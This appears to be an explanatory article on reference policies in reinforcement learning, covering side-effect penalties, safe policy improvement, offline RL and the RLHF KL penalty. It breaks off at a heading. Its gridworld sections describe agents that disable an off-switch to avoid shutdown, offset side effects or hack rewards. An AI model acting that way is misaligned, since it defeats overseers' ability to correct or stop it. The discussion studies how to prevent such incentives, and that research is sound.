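# Reference policies as a source of caution: side-effect baselines, safe policy improvement, offline reinforcement learning and the KL penalty in RLHF

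## What a reference policy is and the four ways it is used

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to choose actions that earn a high numerical score. This causes trouble if the score leaves out something people care about, or if the agent has misjudged which actions score well. A common precaution is to pick a second policy, or way of behaving, that people already trust or at least know well, and to penalize departures from it or forbid them past some point. A reference policy is any policy used in this way to measure or limit an agent's departures. Researchers use reference policies in penalties for side effects, in safe policy improvement, in offline reinforcement learning, and in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for turning raw language models into assistants.

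### States, actions and rewards

For a robot vacuum cleaner in a flat, the state is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, including the robot's position, its battery charge, where the dirt is and whether the vase in the hall is still standing. At each time step the robot takes an action, such as moving, vacuuming or waiting. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

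The usual mathematical model of such a situation is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward function that assigns a number to each state and action, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as an immediate one. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there.

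The return of a policy is its expected discounted total of rewards. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use a rescaled version, which is convenient because it turns the total into a weighted average:

J(π) = (1 − γ) · E( R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … )

Here π is the policy, R₀, R₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and E is the expected value. Adding up the weights by state, or by state and action, gives the policy's occupancy measure, which is the share of discounted time the policy spends in each. If the robot spends 70% of its discounted time vacuuming dirt at a reward of 1, and the rest driving around at a reward of 0, its return is 0.7. Two policies with the same occupancy measure over states and actions therefore have the same return, whatever the reward function.

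The owner of a robot vacuum wants a clean flat with nothing broken, but the manufacturer trains the robot on something it can measure, the amount of dust collected. The owner's wishes are the true reward, and dust collected is the proxy reward. A robot that empties its bin onto the carpet and vacuums up the dust again does very well on the proxy. This is called reward hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues describe a traffic simulator in which autonomous cars, rewarded for the average speed of all vehicles, block the highway on-ramps so that traffic on the highway flows freely while the cars on the ramps stay stuck. Average speed was a reasonable proxy for ordinary driving, since human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely. The researchers argue that designers generally choose a proxy with a typical range of behavior in mind, and that the proxy can be trusted only within that range. A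 reference policy is one way to specify that range.

### Measuring the difference between two policies

In any given state a policy is a list of probabilities, so comparing two policies there means comparing two probability distributions. Write P for the new policy's probabilities and Q for the reference's. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

where the sum runs over the possible choices x. In words, it is the average, over the new policy's choices, of the log of how much likelier the new policy makes them than the reference does. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself, without the logarithm:

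χ²(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ( P(x) / Q(x) − 1 )

Both are zero when the two distributions are identical. Suppose the robot can either go around the vase or squeeze past it. The reference policy goes around 99% of the time and squeezes past 1% of the time, and the new policy does each half the time. Then

KL = 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.01) ≈ −0.342 + 1.956 = 1.614

χ² = 0.5 · (0.5/0.99) + 0.5 · (0.5/0.01) − 1 ≈ 0.25 + 25 − 1 ≈ 24.3

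If squeezing past were a hundred times rarer under the reference, at one time in 10,000, and the new policy stayed the same, KL would rise to about 3.9 and chi-squared to about 2,500. The logarithm compresses large ratios, so KL stays fairly small even when a new policy takes up something the reference almost never does.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) puts a factor of ½ in front of chi-squared, which would make the first figure about 12.1. Without the ½, KL never exceeds chi-squared, so a cap on chi-squared also caps KL. The reverse does not hold, because chi-squared can exceed KL by any amount.

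The order of the arguments in KL matters. If the reference squeezes past the vase half the time and the new policy never does, KL(new‖reference) is ln 2, about 0.69, but KL(reference‖new) is infinite, because the new policy gives zero probability to something the reference does. If instead the reference never squeezes past and the new policy sometimes does, KL(new‖reference) is infinite. KL(new‖reference) therefore penalizes dropping an old behavior much less than starting a new one. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that, as a result, a response with zero probability under the reference language model also has zero probability under the penalized model.

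Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that RLHF penalties usually use this order, called "reverse KL", and that the opposite order is closer to imitation, where the aim is to cover everything the original does. Lambert also warns that KL is not strictly a distance, because a true distance is the same in both directions. Practitioners still say "KL distance", and "distance" is used in the same loose sense below.

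### The common form

With π₀ for the reference policy and D for some measure of difference, most uses of a reference policy take one of two shapes:

maximize J(π) − β · D(π, π₀)

maximize J(π) subject to D(π, π₀) ≤ ε

The penalty in the upper line is a soft limit. The agent may move any distance from the reference if the extra reward exceeds the penalty, and β sets how strong the penalty is. The lower line is a hard limit, which the agent may not exceed however much reward it would gain.

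One might want the soft version because a rule against ever doing anything irreversible would stop an agent from breaking eggs, however much its user wanted an omelette, as Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) point out in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. A penalty of the right size would keep the agent from walking through a vase to save a few seconds, but would still let it make the omelette. The difficulty is that somebody has to find the right size.

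Hard limits are easier to interpret. In one experiment in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026), the reference policy moves along the top of a grid and then down the side. The agent must explore as widely as it can while its occupancy measure differs from the reference's by no more than a set budget. Across budgets of 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0, the agent strayed further from the reference route and covered the grid more evenly as the budget grew.

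In practice the distinction between a hard limit and a penalty can blur, since a program can enforce a limit by adjusting a penalty until the agent complies. Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, examined BEAR, an offline method that raises the penalty weight β when the average divergence is above a threshold and lowers it when the divergence is below. At the recommended threshold, β kept rising, which implies that the agent almost never met the limit, so the intended hard constraint was working as a heavy penalty.

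The subtracted term can measure harm instead of distance. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts β times the rate of harm that an action causes relative to a reference action, which the designer can specify directly or take from an existing policy. The objective has the same form, but a departure from the reference that causes no harm is not penalized.

Safe policy improvement moves further from the common form. The criterion that Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, start from is a limit on lost performance:

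J(π) ≥ J(π₀) − ζ with probability at least 1 − δ

The probability is taken over the environments that are plausible given the data. With ζ = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, a replacement for a robot program whose return is 0.70 must reach at least 0.68 with 95% probability. The new program does not have to resemble the old one. A program that acts differently in every room could pass, while one that differs only at a single doorway could fail because the doorway leads to the stairs. Staying close to the old program is still a way to meet the requirement, because a learner with limited data can be confident only about changes that the data cover. According to the survey *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (2022), many of the algorithms either lower the estimated value of uncertain actions or restrict the set of policies the learner may choose from. The algorithm of Laroche and colleagues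 restricts the set by copying the existing policy's probabilities wherever there is too little data.

The formula can also be used for purposes other than caution about the outcome. *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes KL penalties toward a fixed policy from KL limits between successive versions of the same policy, which are used in training algorithms such as TRPO and PPO. These limits keep training stable, but each one is measured from the latest version, so many small steps can take the policy any distance from where it started. Other algorithms penalize KL from a uniform policy, one that picks every action equally often. This amounts to rewarding randomness and does not imply that the uniform policy is a trustworthy way to behave.

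### The four uses

In work on side effects, the reference is a policy of doing nothing. A designer who rewards a robot for crossing a room will not think to list every object it should leave intact. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare the actual state with the state that would have resulted if the agent had been idle, and reduce the reward according to how much the two differ. Being idle means taking the no-op, an action with the same effect as switching the agent off for one time step. The comparison can assume that the agent has been idle since the start, or only that it skipped its last action. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) divides such penalties into three components (the baseline, the deviation measure and the strength) and finds each difficult to choose in practice.

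Safe policy improvement starts from a policy already in use, such as a dialogue system that experts wrote by hand. The learner has a fixed dataset collected under that policy and may not experiment. Laroche and colleagues give the examples of crop management and clinical tests, where it takes several years to assess a decision, so a bad update could do damage for a long time before anyone noticed. The new policy must, with high probability, do no worse than the old one, up to the stated margin.

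Offline reinforcement learning also works from fixed data, and its reference is the behavior policy, which produced the data. The learner's value estimates are unreliable for actions that rarely appear in the data, and a learner that picks the action with the highest estimate will tend to pick ones it has overestimated. Behavior regularization counters this by keeping the new policy close to the behavior policy. Often nobody has written the behavior policy down, and the data may come from several people or programs. Wu and colleagues define it as the frequency of each action in each state of the dataset, and many methods fit a model to those frequencies and use it in place of the behavior policy.

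In RLHF the policy is a language model, the state is a prompt and the action is a whole response. People compare pairs of responses, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is then trained to score well on those predictions. The reference model is a frozen copy of the language model, usually from just before this stage, and the training objective subtracts β times the language model's KL divergence from this copy. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations as of 2026 use such a penalty. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that staying near a reference can suppress valuable improvements and obscures the deeper question of what the model should optimize.

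### Five questions

The four uses look more alike on paper than they are. Five questions bring out the differences:

1. Where does the reference come from?
2. What does the method compare: states of the world, action probabilities, time spent in states, or returns?
3. Is the limit soft or hard?
4. Which error do the designers fear?
5. What does the method guarantee?

| Use | Source of the reference | What the method compares | Limit |
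|---|---|---|---|
| Side-effect penalties | Designer's definition of doing nothing | States | Soft |
| Safe policy improvement | Policy already in service | Returns | Hard, up to a margin and a probability |
| Behavior regularization | The dataset, often through an estimate | Action probabilities | Usually soft |
| RLHF | Earlier version of the same model | Probabilities of responses | Soft |

The table omits time spent in states because it is not the standard choice in any of the four uses, though some offline methods rely on it. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend it as a defense against reward hacking.

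Laidlaw and colleagues distinguish offline reinforcement learning from reward hacking, the problem they study, by the source of error, even though the formulas look similar. In offline learning the data cover too little, whereas in reward hacking the reward itself is wrong, and more data about the environment would only help the agent exploit it. Safe policy improvement also addresses limited data, while side-effect penalties address a faulty reward, since they exist to catch what the reward function omits. RLHF has some of both problems, because its reward model is a proxy fitted to a limited set of comparisons.

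Any guarantee is relative to the reference policy and can be no better than it. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) state explicitly that safe policy improvement yields a new policy that outperforms a given one with high probability, but assumes that the given one is safe. If the robot's factory program knocks over the vase every week, a replacement that does the same does not violate the guarantee.

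### What "baseline" means

Much of this literature uses "baseline" where "reference" would do, and the word's meaning varies by field. In work on side effects, a baseline is a state of the world, such as the hall with the vase still standing. Krakovna and colleagues also use "baseline policy" for the policy that generates that state. In safe policy improvement, the baseline is the existing policy. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, define a "baseline value" as a number, the return if nobody deploys the agent, and use it to separate beneficial from detrimental performance. In experimental papers generally, including Wu and colleagues', "baselines" are the competing methods in a comparison.

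Policy-gradient methods, which train an agent by adjusting its action probabilities, use a baseline to reduce noise, not to make the agent cautious. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the rule that the size of each update depends on Q(s,a) − b(s), where Q(s,a) is the expected return after action a in state s, and b(s) is the baseline. If two actions lead to returns of 101 and 99, a baseline of 100 turns these into +1 and −1, which makes the updates much less noisy. The average update doesn't change, because the probabilities of all actions in a state sum to one, so a term that is the same for every action cancels out. The baseline therefore doesn't make the agent any less free to depart from its old behavior.

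## The inaction baseline and the stepwise inaction baseline

A penalty for side effects compares the world as it is with some other state of the world, and the designer has to decide which. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, chose the world in which nobody ever managed to switch the agent on. They had in mind a very powerful AI with a harmless-sounding goal. An instruction to filter spam, for example, is compatible with shutting down the internet. The list of things such a system must leave alone grows with its power, so they proposed subtracting a general penalty for impact instead:

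U = u − μR

Here u scores the task, R measures the impact, and μ sets how much the impact counts. The proposal caps u but not R, so that success at the task cannot outweigh an unlimited impact. R depends on how far the likely future in which the AI receives a start signal differs from the likely future in which it doesn't. This comparison requires some chance that the AI stays off, so the imagined signal travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of interrupting it.

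Almost anything an agent does changes something, if only the positions of a few particles, and chaotic processes such as the weather magnify small changes. Armstrong and Levinstein suggested, among other things, comparing the probabilities of coarse facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka or the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They thought that a superintelligent AI would need millions or billions of such facts. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Krakovna credited them with introducing the comparison with inaction, but described their treatment as more philosophical. Krakovna wanted to know what a measure of impact would do in a specific example.

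### Three baselines

Krakovna and colleagues wrote the agent's total reward at each time step as

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

where sₜ is the state at time t, aₜ is the action and r is the task reward. The baseline state is s′, the deviation measure d turns the difference between the actual state and the baseline state into a number, and β is the strength of the penalty. The designer can choose the baseline and the deviation measure separately. This makes it possible to change one while keeping the other fixed, and so to find out which of them causes a given kind of bad behavior.

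They compared three baselines:

- **Starting state:** s′ₜ = s₀, the state when the agent began.
- **Inaction:** s′ₜ = sₜ⁽⁰⁾, the state at time t had the agent done nothing since the start.
- **Stepwise inaction:** s′ₜ = sₜ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾, the state at time t had the agent acted as it did until time t − 1 and then done nothing instead of its last action.

The number in brackets is the time at which the imagined agent stops acting. "Doing nothing" here means taking the no-op, which differs slightly from Armstrong and Levinstein's idea of an agent that nobody switched on. As *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* points out, an agent can influence its surroundings just by being present. For example, people will walk around an idle robot in a hallway.

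### Interference and offsetting

The starting state is the obvious baseline, and it works well if the agent is the only thing that changes the world. Krakovna and colleagues built a gridworld called Sushi, a simple game on a grid of squares, to show what happens when the world also changes on its own. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi one square to the right after every action, and a hungry person eats the sushi if it reaches the end. The agent earns a reward for reaching a goal square. One route to the goal knocks the sushi off the belt, and another of the same length leaves it alone.

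The starting state contained sushi, so the agent incurs a penalty once the person has eaten it, even though the agent had nothing to do with that. The agent can reduce this penalty by stopping the person from eating the sushi. This is interference, in which the agent prevents a change that would have happened without it in order to lower the penalty. Adjusting β does not help, because the agent gives up nothing by knocking the sushi off the belt, so even a tiny penalty makes doing so worthwhile.

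The inaction baseline removes the incentive, because the person also eats the sushi in the world where the agent does nothing. In the AXRP interview, Krakovna gave a more general condition from a later paper, that an agent with no task reward should have no better policy than the baseline policy. The inaction baseline meets this condition in a world without chance events, because an idle agent's actual state and baseline state are identical, so the penalty is zero.

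Chance events complicate this. Suppose the person comes in to eat the sushi one time in ten. The agent should leave the sushi alone when the person is going to come, and it should not destroy the sushi when the person isn't. The comparison therefore has to be with a particular course of events, not an average over all of them. A designer can reproduce a course of events in a simulation by fixing the random numbers, but Krakovna did not know how to do the equivalent in the real world.

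The inaction baseline has a different problem, which Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated with a vase on the conveyor belt. The vase will break if it reaches the end, and the agent earns a one-time reward for taking it off. Because the vase breaks in the inaction baseline, an agent that rescues it incurs a penalty at every later step for the difference from that baseline. The agent keeps the reward whatever happens afterwards, so it has an incentive to put the vase back on the belt and let it break, a behavior called offsetting.

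Suppose the agent receives a penalty of 0.2 for each step the vase is intact, and 16 steps remain. Leaving the vase in safety gives a total penalty of 3.2, while putting it back and letting it break within three steps gives 0.6. Lowering β shrinks both totals in proportion, so putting the vase back still gives the smaller penalty. A high enough β would deter the agent from rescuing the vase at all.

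*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent this. When the agent takes the vase off the belt, it incurs a penalty in the same step in which it earns the reward. At the next step, the vase is already off the belt and would stay intact if the agent did nothing. An intact vase therefore brings no further penalty, and the agent gains nothing by putting it back. The incentive to interfere with the sushi does not return either, because the belt carries the sushi along when the agent does nothing. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts the stepwise baseline because it penalizes each action only once and does not penalize inaction.

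Turner and colleagues also point out that each baseline involves an assumption about why the world is in good condition. Using the starting state as the baseline assumes that the world was already well arranged when the agent arrived. Using the inaction baseline assumes that processes already under way will arrange it well. The stepwise baseline allows for people and other processes that keep rearranging the world in response to the agent's actions. All of this assumes that doing nothing is safe, which would not be true for an agent driving a car. Krakovna now thinks that some offsetting is desirable and no longer favors the stepwise baseline.

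### Measuring the deviation

A simple deviation measure is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max over π of E( γᵣᴺ )

where N is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from x to y, and γᵣ is a discount factor of at most 1. If γᵣ is 0.99, a state that is reliably ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90. If γᵣ is 1, distance does not matter and reachability is simply the probability of ever getting there. The unreachability measure is

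d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = 1 − R(sₜ; s′ₜ)

This penalty reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so an agent that has broken one vase can break another hundred without increasing it.

Krakovna and colleagues therefore proposed relative reachability, which takes every possible state into account:

d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) · Σ max( R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0 )

The sum runs over all states s, and |S| is the number of states, so the expression is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline.

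One of their examples is a room with two vases, either of which the agent can break. The room has four possible states: both vases intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. The agent can reach all four from the intact room but only two after it breaks the first vase, so with γᵣ = 1 the penalty is 2/4, or 0.5. If it breaks both, only one state remains reachable and the penalty is 0.75. The unreachability measure would be 1 in both cases. If the second vase would have broken anyway and the agent breaks the first one instead, relative reachability is 0.25, because the agent has lost access to one state and the state it has gained does not reduce the penalty.

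That last property distinguishes relative reachability from a penalty on lost empowerment, which is a measure of how much control an agent has over the future. Krakovna and colleagues note that if the agent replaced the sushi on the belt with a vase, its empowerment might stay the same, in which case the penalty would not cover the destruction of the sushi.

Relative reachability becomes less sensitive as the damage grows. In a room with many vases, each broken vase halves the number of states the agent can still reach, so the penalty for breaking k vases is 1 − 1/2ᵏ. The seventh vase adds less than 0.01, and the penalty for breaking ten is almost as large as the penalty for breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting the states, since people value access to some states much more than to others. Suitable weights might also reduce this problem.

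Turner and colleagues replaced states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions R₁, R₂ and so on, in addition to the reward R for its task. The agent does not try to earn the auxiliary rewards, but it incurs a penalty for changing how much of them it could earn. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the discounted total of Rᵢ that the agent could collect if it took action a in state s and then did its best to maximize Rᵢ. With ∅ for the no-op, the formulas are

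Penalty(s, a) = Σ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

Scale(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

where λ plays the role of β. Suppose there are two auxiliary rewards, and that the agent could collect 60 of one and 40 of the other after doing nothing. If pushing a crate would change these to 45 and 43, the penalty is 15 + 3 = 18 and the scale is 100. With λ = 0.67, the agent loses about 0.12. Dividing by the scale makes the result independent of the units of the auxiliary rewards, as long as they all use the same units.

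Turner and colleagues developed AUP because they expect designers to get the reward function wrong and want to correct it later. The correction comes too late if the agent has already broken the equipment it needs. They assume that an agent's ability to achieve one goal tends to go along with its ability to achieve many others, so preserving some of these abilities will usually preserve the one that matters, even if the correct reward function is not among the auxiliary ones. Turner's blog post *Towards a New Impact Measure*, which sets out an early version of the method, explains that the agent's own abilities stand in for what people can achieve, which is harder to formalize.

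Relative reachability is approximately a special case of AUP, with one auxiliary reward for each state, given when the agent reaches that state. The two methods differ in how they treat increases in what the agent can achieve, which affects whether an agent allows itself to be switched off.

### Delayed effects

The stepwise baseline leaves a loophole for delayed effects if the agent compares only the present state with the baseline state. Suppose the agent puts a vase on the conveyor belt. One step later the vase is still intact, so the immediate change is small. When the vase breaks, it also breaks in the baseline, which by then includes the agent's decision to put it there, so the agent is never penalized for the breakage.

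To close the loophole, the agent has to look ahead. An inaction rollout is a prediction of what will happen if the agent does nothing from a given state onwards. The agent computes one rollout from its actual state and another from the baseline state, and compares them. In this example, the vase breaks in the rollout from the actual state but not in the one from the baseline state.

*Towards a New Impact Measure* illustrates this with a plan to open a door, walk across the room and sit down. To calculate the penalty for opening the door, the agent compares opening it and then waiting with waiting from the start. For the walk, it compares walking and then waiting with only waiting, with the door already open in both cases. Each action has its own penalty, and no penalty is negative, so the agent cannot lower the total by offsetting an earlier action.

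Turner and colleagues use an off-switch to show how much rollouts can matter. Suppose people will shut the agent down unless it disables the switch within the first two time steps. There is one auxiliary reward, which pays 1 per step for as long as the agent is running. An agent that disables the switch immediately can collect this reward forever, so the value of disabling is

1/(1 − γ) = 250 at γ = 0.996

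The value of doing nothing for one step is nearly as high, because the agent can still disable the switch at the second step. Turner and colleagues put it at γ/(1 − γ), or 249. The penalty for disabling the switch is therefore only 1. (On their definition of the auxiliary reward, the two values should strictly be equal and the penalty zero, which makes the problem slightly worse.)

The one-step comparison goes wrong because it assumes the agent will do its best to stay on after the no-op. In an inaction rollout, the agent keeps doing nothing, and people shut it down. Its auxiliary value is then zero, so the penalty for disabling the switch is the full 1/(1 − γ), or 250.

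The two groups compute rollouts differently. Turner and colleagues compare the two predictions at a single later time, which is simple but misses anything that happens after that. Krakovna and colleagues take a weighted average over all later times. If V(s) is the value of a state according to some goal, and s⁽ᵏ⁾ is the state after k steps of doing nothing, they replace V(s) with

RV(s) = (1 − γ) · Σ γᵏ · V(s⁽ᵏ⁾)

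where k runs from 0 upwards. A vase that will break in two steps thus already lowers the value of the present state.

Both versions need a model to predict what would happen if the agent did nothing. They also evaluate an action as though the agent could never act again. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* gives the example of a jump, where the agent takes off in the rollout but cannot prepare to land. The penalty may therefore be far too high for an action that is safe only as part of a sequence. The paper proposes rolling out a different policy from the actual state, such as the agent's current policy.

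### Penalizing losses or all change

Relative reachability as defined above penalizes only losses, because max(x, 0) is zero for any state that has become easier to reach. AUP uses the absolute value, so it penalizes gains as well. This seems perverse at first, since designers would not normally object to an agent becoming better able to do what they want.

Turner and colleagues use shutdown to justify penalizing gains as well as losses. If people are about to switch the agent off, doing nothing leaves it unable to achieve anything. Hiding from them or disabling the switch increases what it can achieve compared with that baseline. A penalty on losses alone does not discourage this, but AUP counts the jump from 0 to 250 in the example above as a large impact. AUP also penalizes an agent for switching itself off when nobody was going to do so, because it would lose abilities it would otherwise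 have kept.

Krakovna objected to this in a comment on the LessWrong copy of the post, which Turner published under the name TurnTrout. An agent penalized for gaining abilities may settle for a worse solution than safety requires. A switch that stops the agent could also be either a signal from its supervisor, which it should respect, or just an obstacle, which it should remove, and nothing in the gridworld indicates which it is. Penalizing gains makes the agent leave the switch alone in both cases, which is wrong if the switch is just an obstacle.

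### Krakovna and colleagues' experiments

Both groups tested their designs in gridworlds, which Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, calls "toy" environments. The experiments have been influential because they let researchers test arguments about impact in code. They show which incentives a given formula creates in a tiny world, but they are not evidence about how current AI systems behave.

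Krakovna and colleagues used tabular Q-learning, in which the agent keeps a table of the estimated return for every action in every state and updates it as it gains experience. Each run lasted 10,000 episodes. The agent began by acting at random, explored less and less over the first 9,000 episodes, and did not explore at all in the last 1,000. The researchers averaged the results over 20 random seeds and rescaled the scores so that 1 represented the best possible behavior and 0 the undesired behavior, such as offsetting.

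For each penalty in each environment, they tried eight values of β between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one with the best average performance over the last 100 episodes. This measure reflected what the designer really wanted, and the agent could not observe it. Choosing β this way favors the penalties, since a real designer who could measure true performance would have less need of a penalty. The failures are therefore more informative than the successes, because a failure means that none of the eight values worked, while a success means only that at least one did.

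The Future of Life Institute notes that the conveyor-belt environments test whether the penalty itself introduces bad incentives. An agent without a penalty should therefore do well in them, and it scored 0.8 in Sushi and 0.98 in Vase. In Sushi, this agent has no reason to prefer either route and sometimes takes the one that removes the dish.

The third environment, Box, tests whether a penalty prevents a real side effect. A box blocks the way to the goal. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box into a corner, where it stays stuck. The agent can also take a slightly longer route and push the box to the side, where it can move it again. An agent without a penalty took the shortest route and scored 0.

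| Environment | Deviation measure | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Unreachability | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Sushi | Relative reachability, attainable utility | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Vase | Unreachability or relative reachability, discounted | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Vase | Unreachability, undiscounted | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Vase | Relative reachability, undiscounted, losses only | Pass | Pass | Pass |
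| Vase | Relative reachability, undiscounted, all change | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Vase | Attainable utility, losses only | Pass | Mixed | Pass |
| Vase | Attainable utility, all change | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Box | Unreachability | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Box | Relative reachability, attainable utility | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Unreachability passes Sushi with the starting-state baseline for the wrong reason. The agent cannot return to the exact starting state whatever it does, so the penalty is always at its maximum and does not affect the choice of route. Krakovna called this an artifact of the gridworld in the AXRP interview. Unreachability fails Box for a similar reason. Once the agent has pushed the box in either direction, it is on the other side and cannot restore the original arrangement, so both routes receive the maximum penalty.

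The results for Vase depend on discounting. If γᵣ is below 1, states with a broken vase are a few steps further away once the agent has rescued the vase. This leaves a small penalty, which the agent can remove by putting the vase back. If γᵣ is 1, the agent can still reach those states and the extra steps do not matter, so there is no penalty to offset. A penalty on all change still leads to offsetting, because the rescue has made new states reachable. The mixed result for attainable utility is probably because learning had not converged.

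*Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a summary of this work and Turner and colleagues' paper, describes the deviation measure as a filter on the baseline. The baseline causes interference and offsetting, but a suitable deviation measure can hide them. In the Box environment, the deviation measure causes the failure, so changing the baseline does not help. Relative reachability and attainable utility passed all three tests with the stepwise baseline. Undiscounted relative reachability also passed them with the inaction baseline when it penalized only losses.

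In the Vase test, the agent earned its reward for taking the vase off the belt. In an early version, it repeatedly put the vase back and took it off again to collect more reward. Krakovna recounted that the researchers prevented this by arranging the grid so that an agent that puts the vase back can never catch up with the vase. A reward for every step with an intact vase would have removed both this exploit and the incentive for offsetting, so the offsetting in this test is partly due to a badly designed reward.

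Krakovna and colleagues also ran an off-switch test with the starting-state and inaction baselines. With the inaction baseline, agents penalized only for losses of reachability or attainable utility disabled the switch, while agents penalized for any change in either did not. They have no results for the stepwise baseline because their way of computing rollouts assumes a deterministic environment, and this one was not deterministic.

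### Turner and colleagues' experiments

Turner and colleagues used five gridworlds, each of which tempts the agent into a particular side effect:

- **Options:** pushing a crate into a corner, as in Box.
- **Damage:** bumping into a person who is pacing back and forth.
- **Correction:** disabling an off-switch.
- **Offset:** rescuing a vase and then putting it back on the belt.
- **Interference:** stopping a pallet that is on its way to a person.

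The agent earned 1 point for completing its task. If it caused the side effect, the researchers subtracted 2 points from its score, a penalty the agent did not observe. In Correction, the agent cannot reach the goal without disabling the switch, so the best outcome is to leave the task unfinished.

Each trial used randomly drawn auxiliary rewards, each giving every state a number between 0 and 1. The defaults were 30 auxiliary rewards, γ = 0.996 and λ = 0.67. The agent learned the values of these rewards by acting at random for 4,000 episodes and then mostly following its best current policy for another 2,000. The basic version, "model-free" AUP, uses only these learned values and the one-step comparison with the no-op. Most of the other agents had a perfect model of the environment, planned nine steps ahead and used inaction rollouts.

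In learning curves averaged over 50 trials, model-free AUP succeeded in four of the environments and failed in Correction. The failure follows from the calculation above. A one-step comparison barely penalizes disabling the switch, because an agent that does nothing now could still disable it at the next step. The full version of AUP, which uses a model and rollouts, did not disable the switch.

As few as five random auxiliary rewards were enough. The researchers argue that if an agent's ability to pursue one goal had little to do with its ability to pursue another, they would have needed an enormous number of random rewards before finding one that resembled "don't have side effects". The result supports their assumption that these abilities are correlated, but only for small grids, where almost any goal depends on being able to move around. A richer world has more goals that an agent could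 ruin without affecting most of the others.

The strength λ had a sharp upper limit. Reaching the goal ends the episode, after which the agent can earn no auxiliary reward. The penalty for this step therefore equals the scale, and the agent's total reward for finishing is 1 − λ. At λ = 0.67 this is 0.33, but above λ = 1 it is negative and the agent never finishes. Low values of λ allowed the side effect in Options. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high value and lowering it until the agent does something useful.

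They changed one part of the design at a time to find out which parts mattered. They also tested relative reachability with the inaction baseline and a penalty only on losses.

| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP with model and rollouts | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Model-free AUP | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
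| AUP, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The failures match the arguments for each choice. With the starting-state baseline, the agent intervened to stop the pallet. With the inaction baseline, it rescued the vase and put it back. With a penalty on losses only, it disabled the off-switch. Relative reachability failed two tests, but Turner and colleagues attribute this to its baseline and to its penalizing only losses. They expected it to pass all five with the stepwise baseline and a penalty on all change. The table therefore does not show that auxiliary goals are a better basis for a penalty than reachable states.

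The two groups wrote their programs separately and got similar results, which makes it somewhat less likely that the results come from programming errors. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* mentions one exception. With the starting-state baseline, Krakovna and colleagues' agents left the off-switch alone, while Turner and colleagues' agent disabled it.

AUP is more practical to compute. Exact relative reachability requires computing how reachable every state is from every other state, which means about 100 million pairs in a world with 10,000 states. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that this is not feasible beyond gridworlds. AUP needs one learned value function for each auxiliary reward, however many states there are, and Turner later applied it to larger environments based on Conway's Game of Life.

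## When doing nothing is a poor standard

In the gridworlds described so far, an agent that does nothing causes little harm. The person eats the sushi, the pallet arrives, and at worst a vase falls off a conveyor belt. In other environments, inaction can cause a crash or leave somebody trapped. There are also some environments where almost any action leads to a very different world than doing nothing would.

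### Dangerous no-ops

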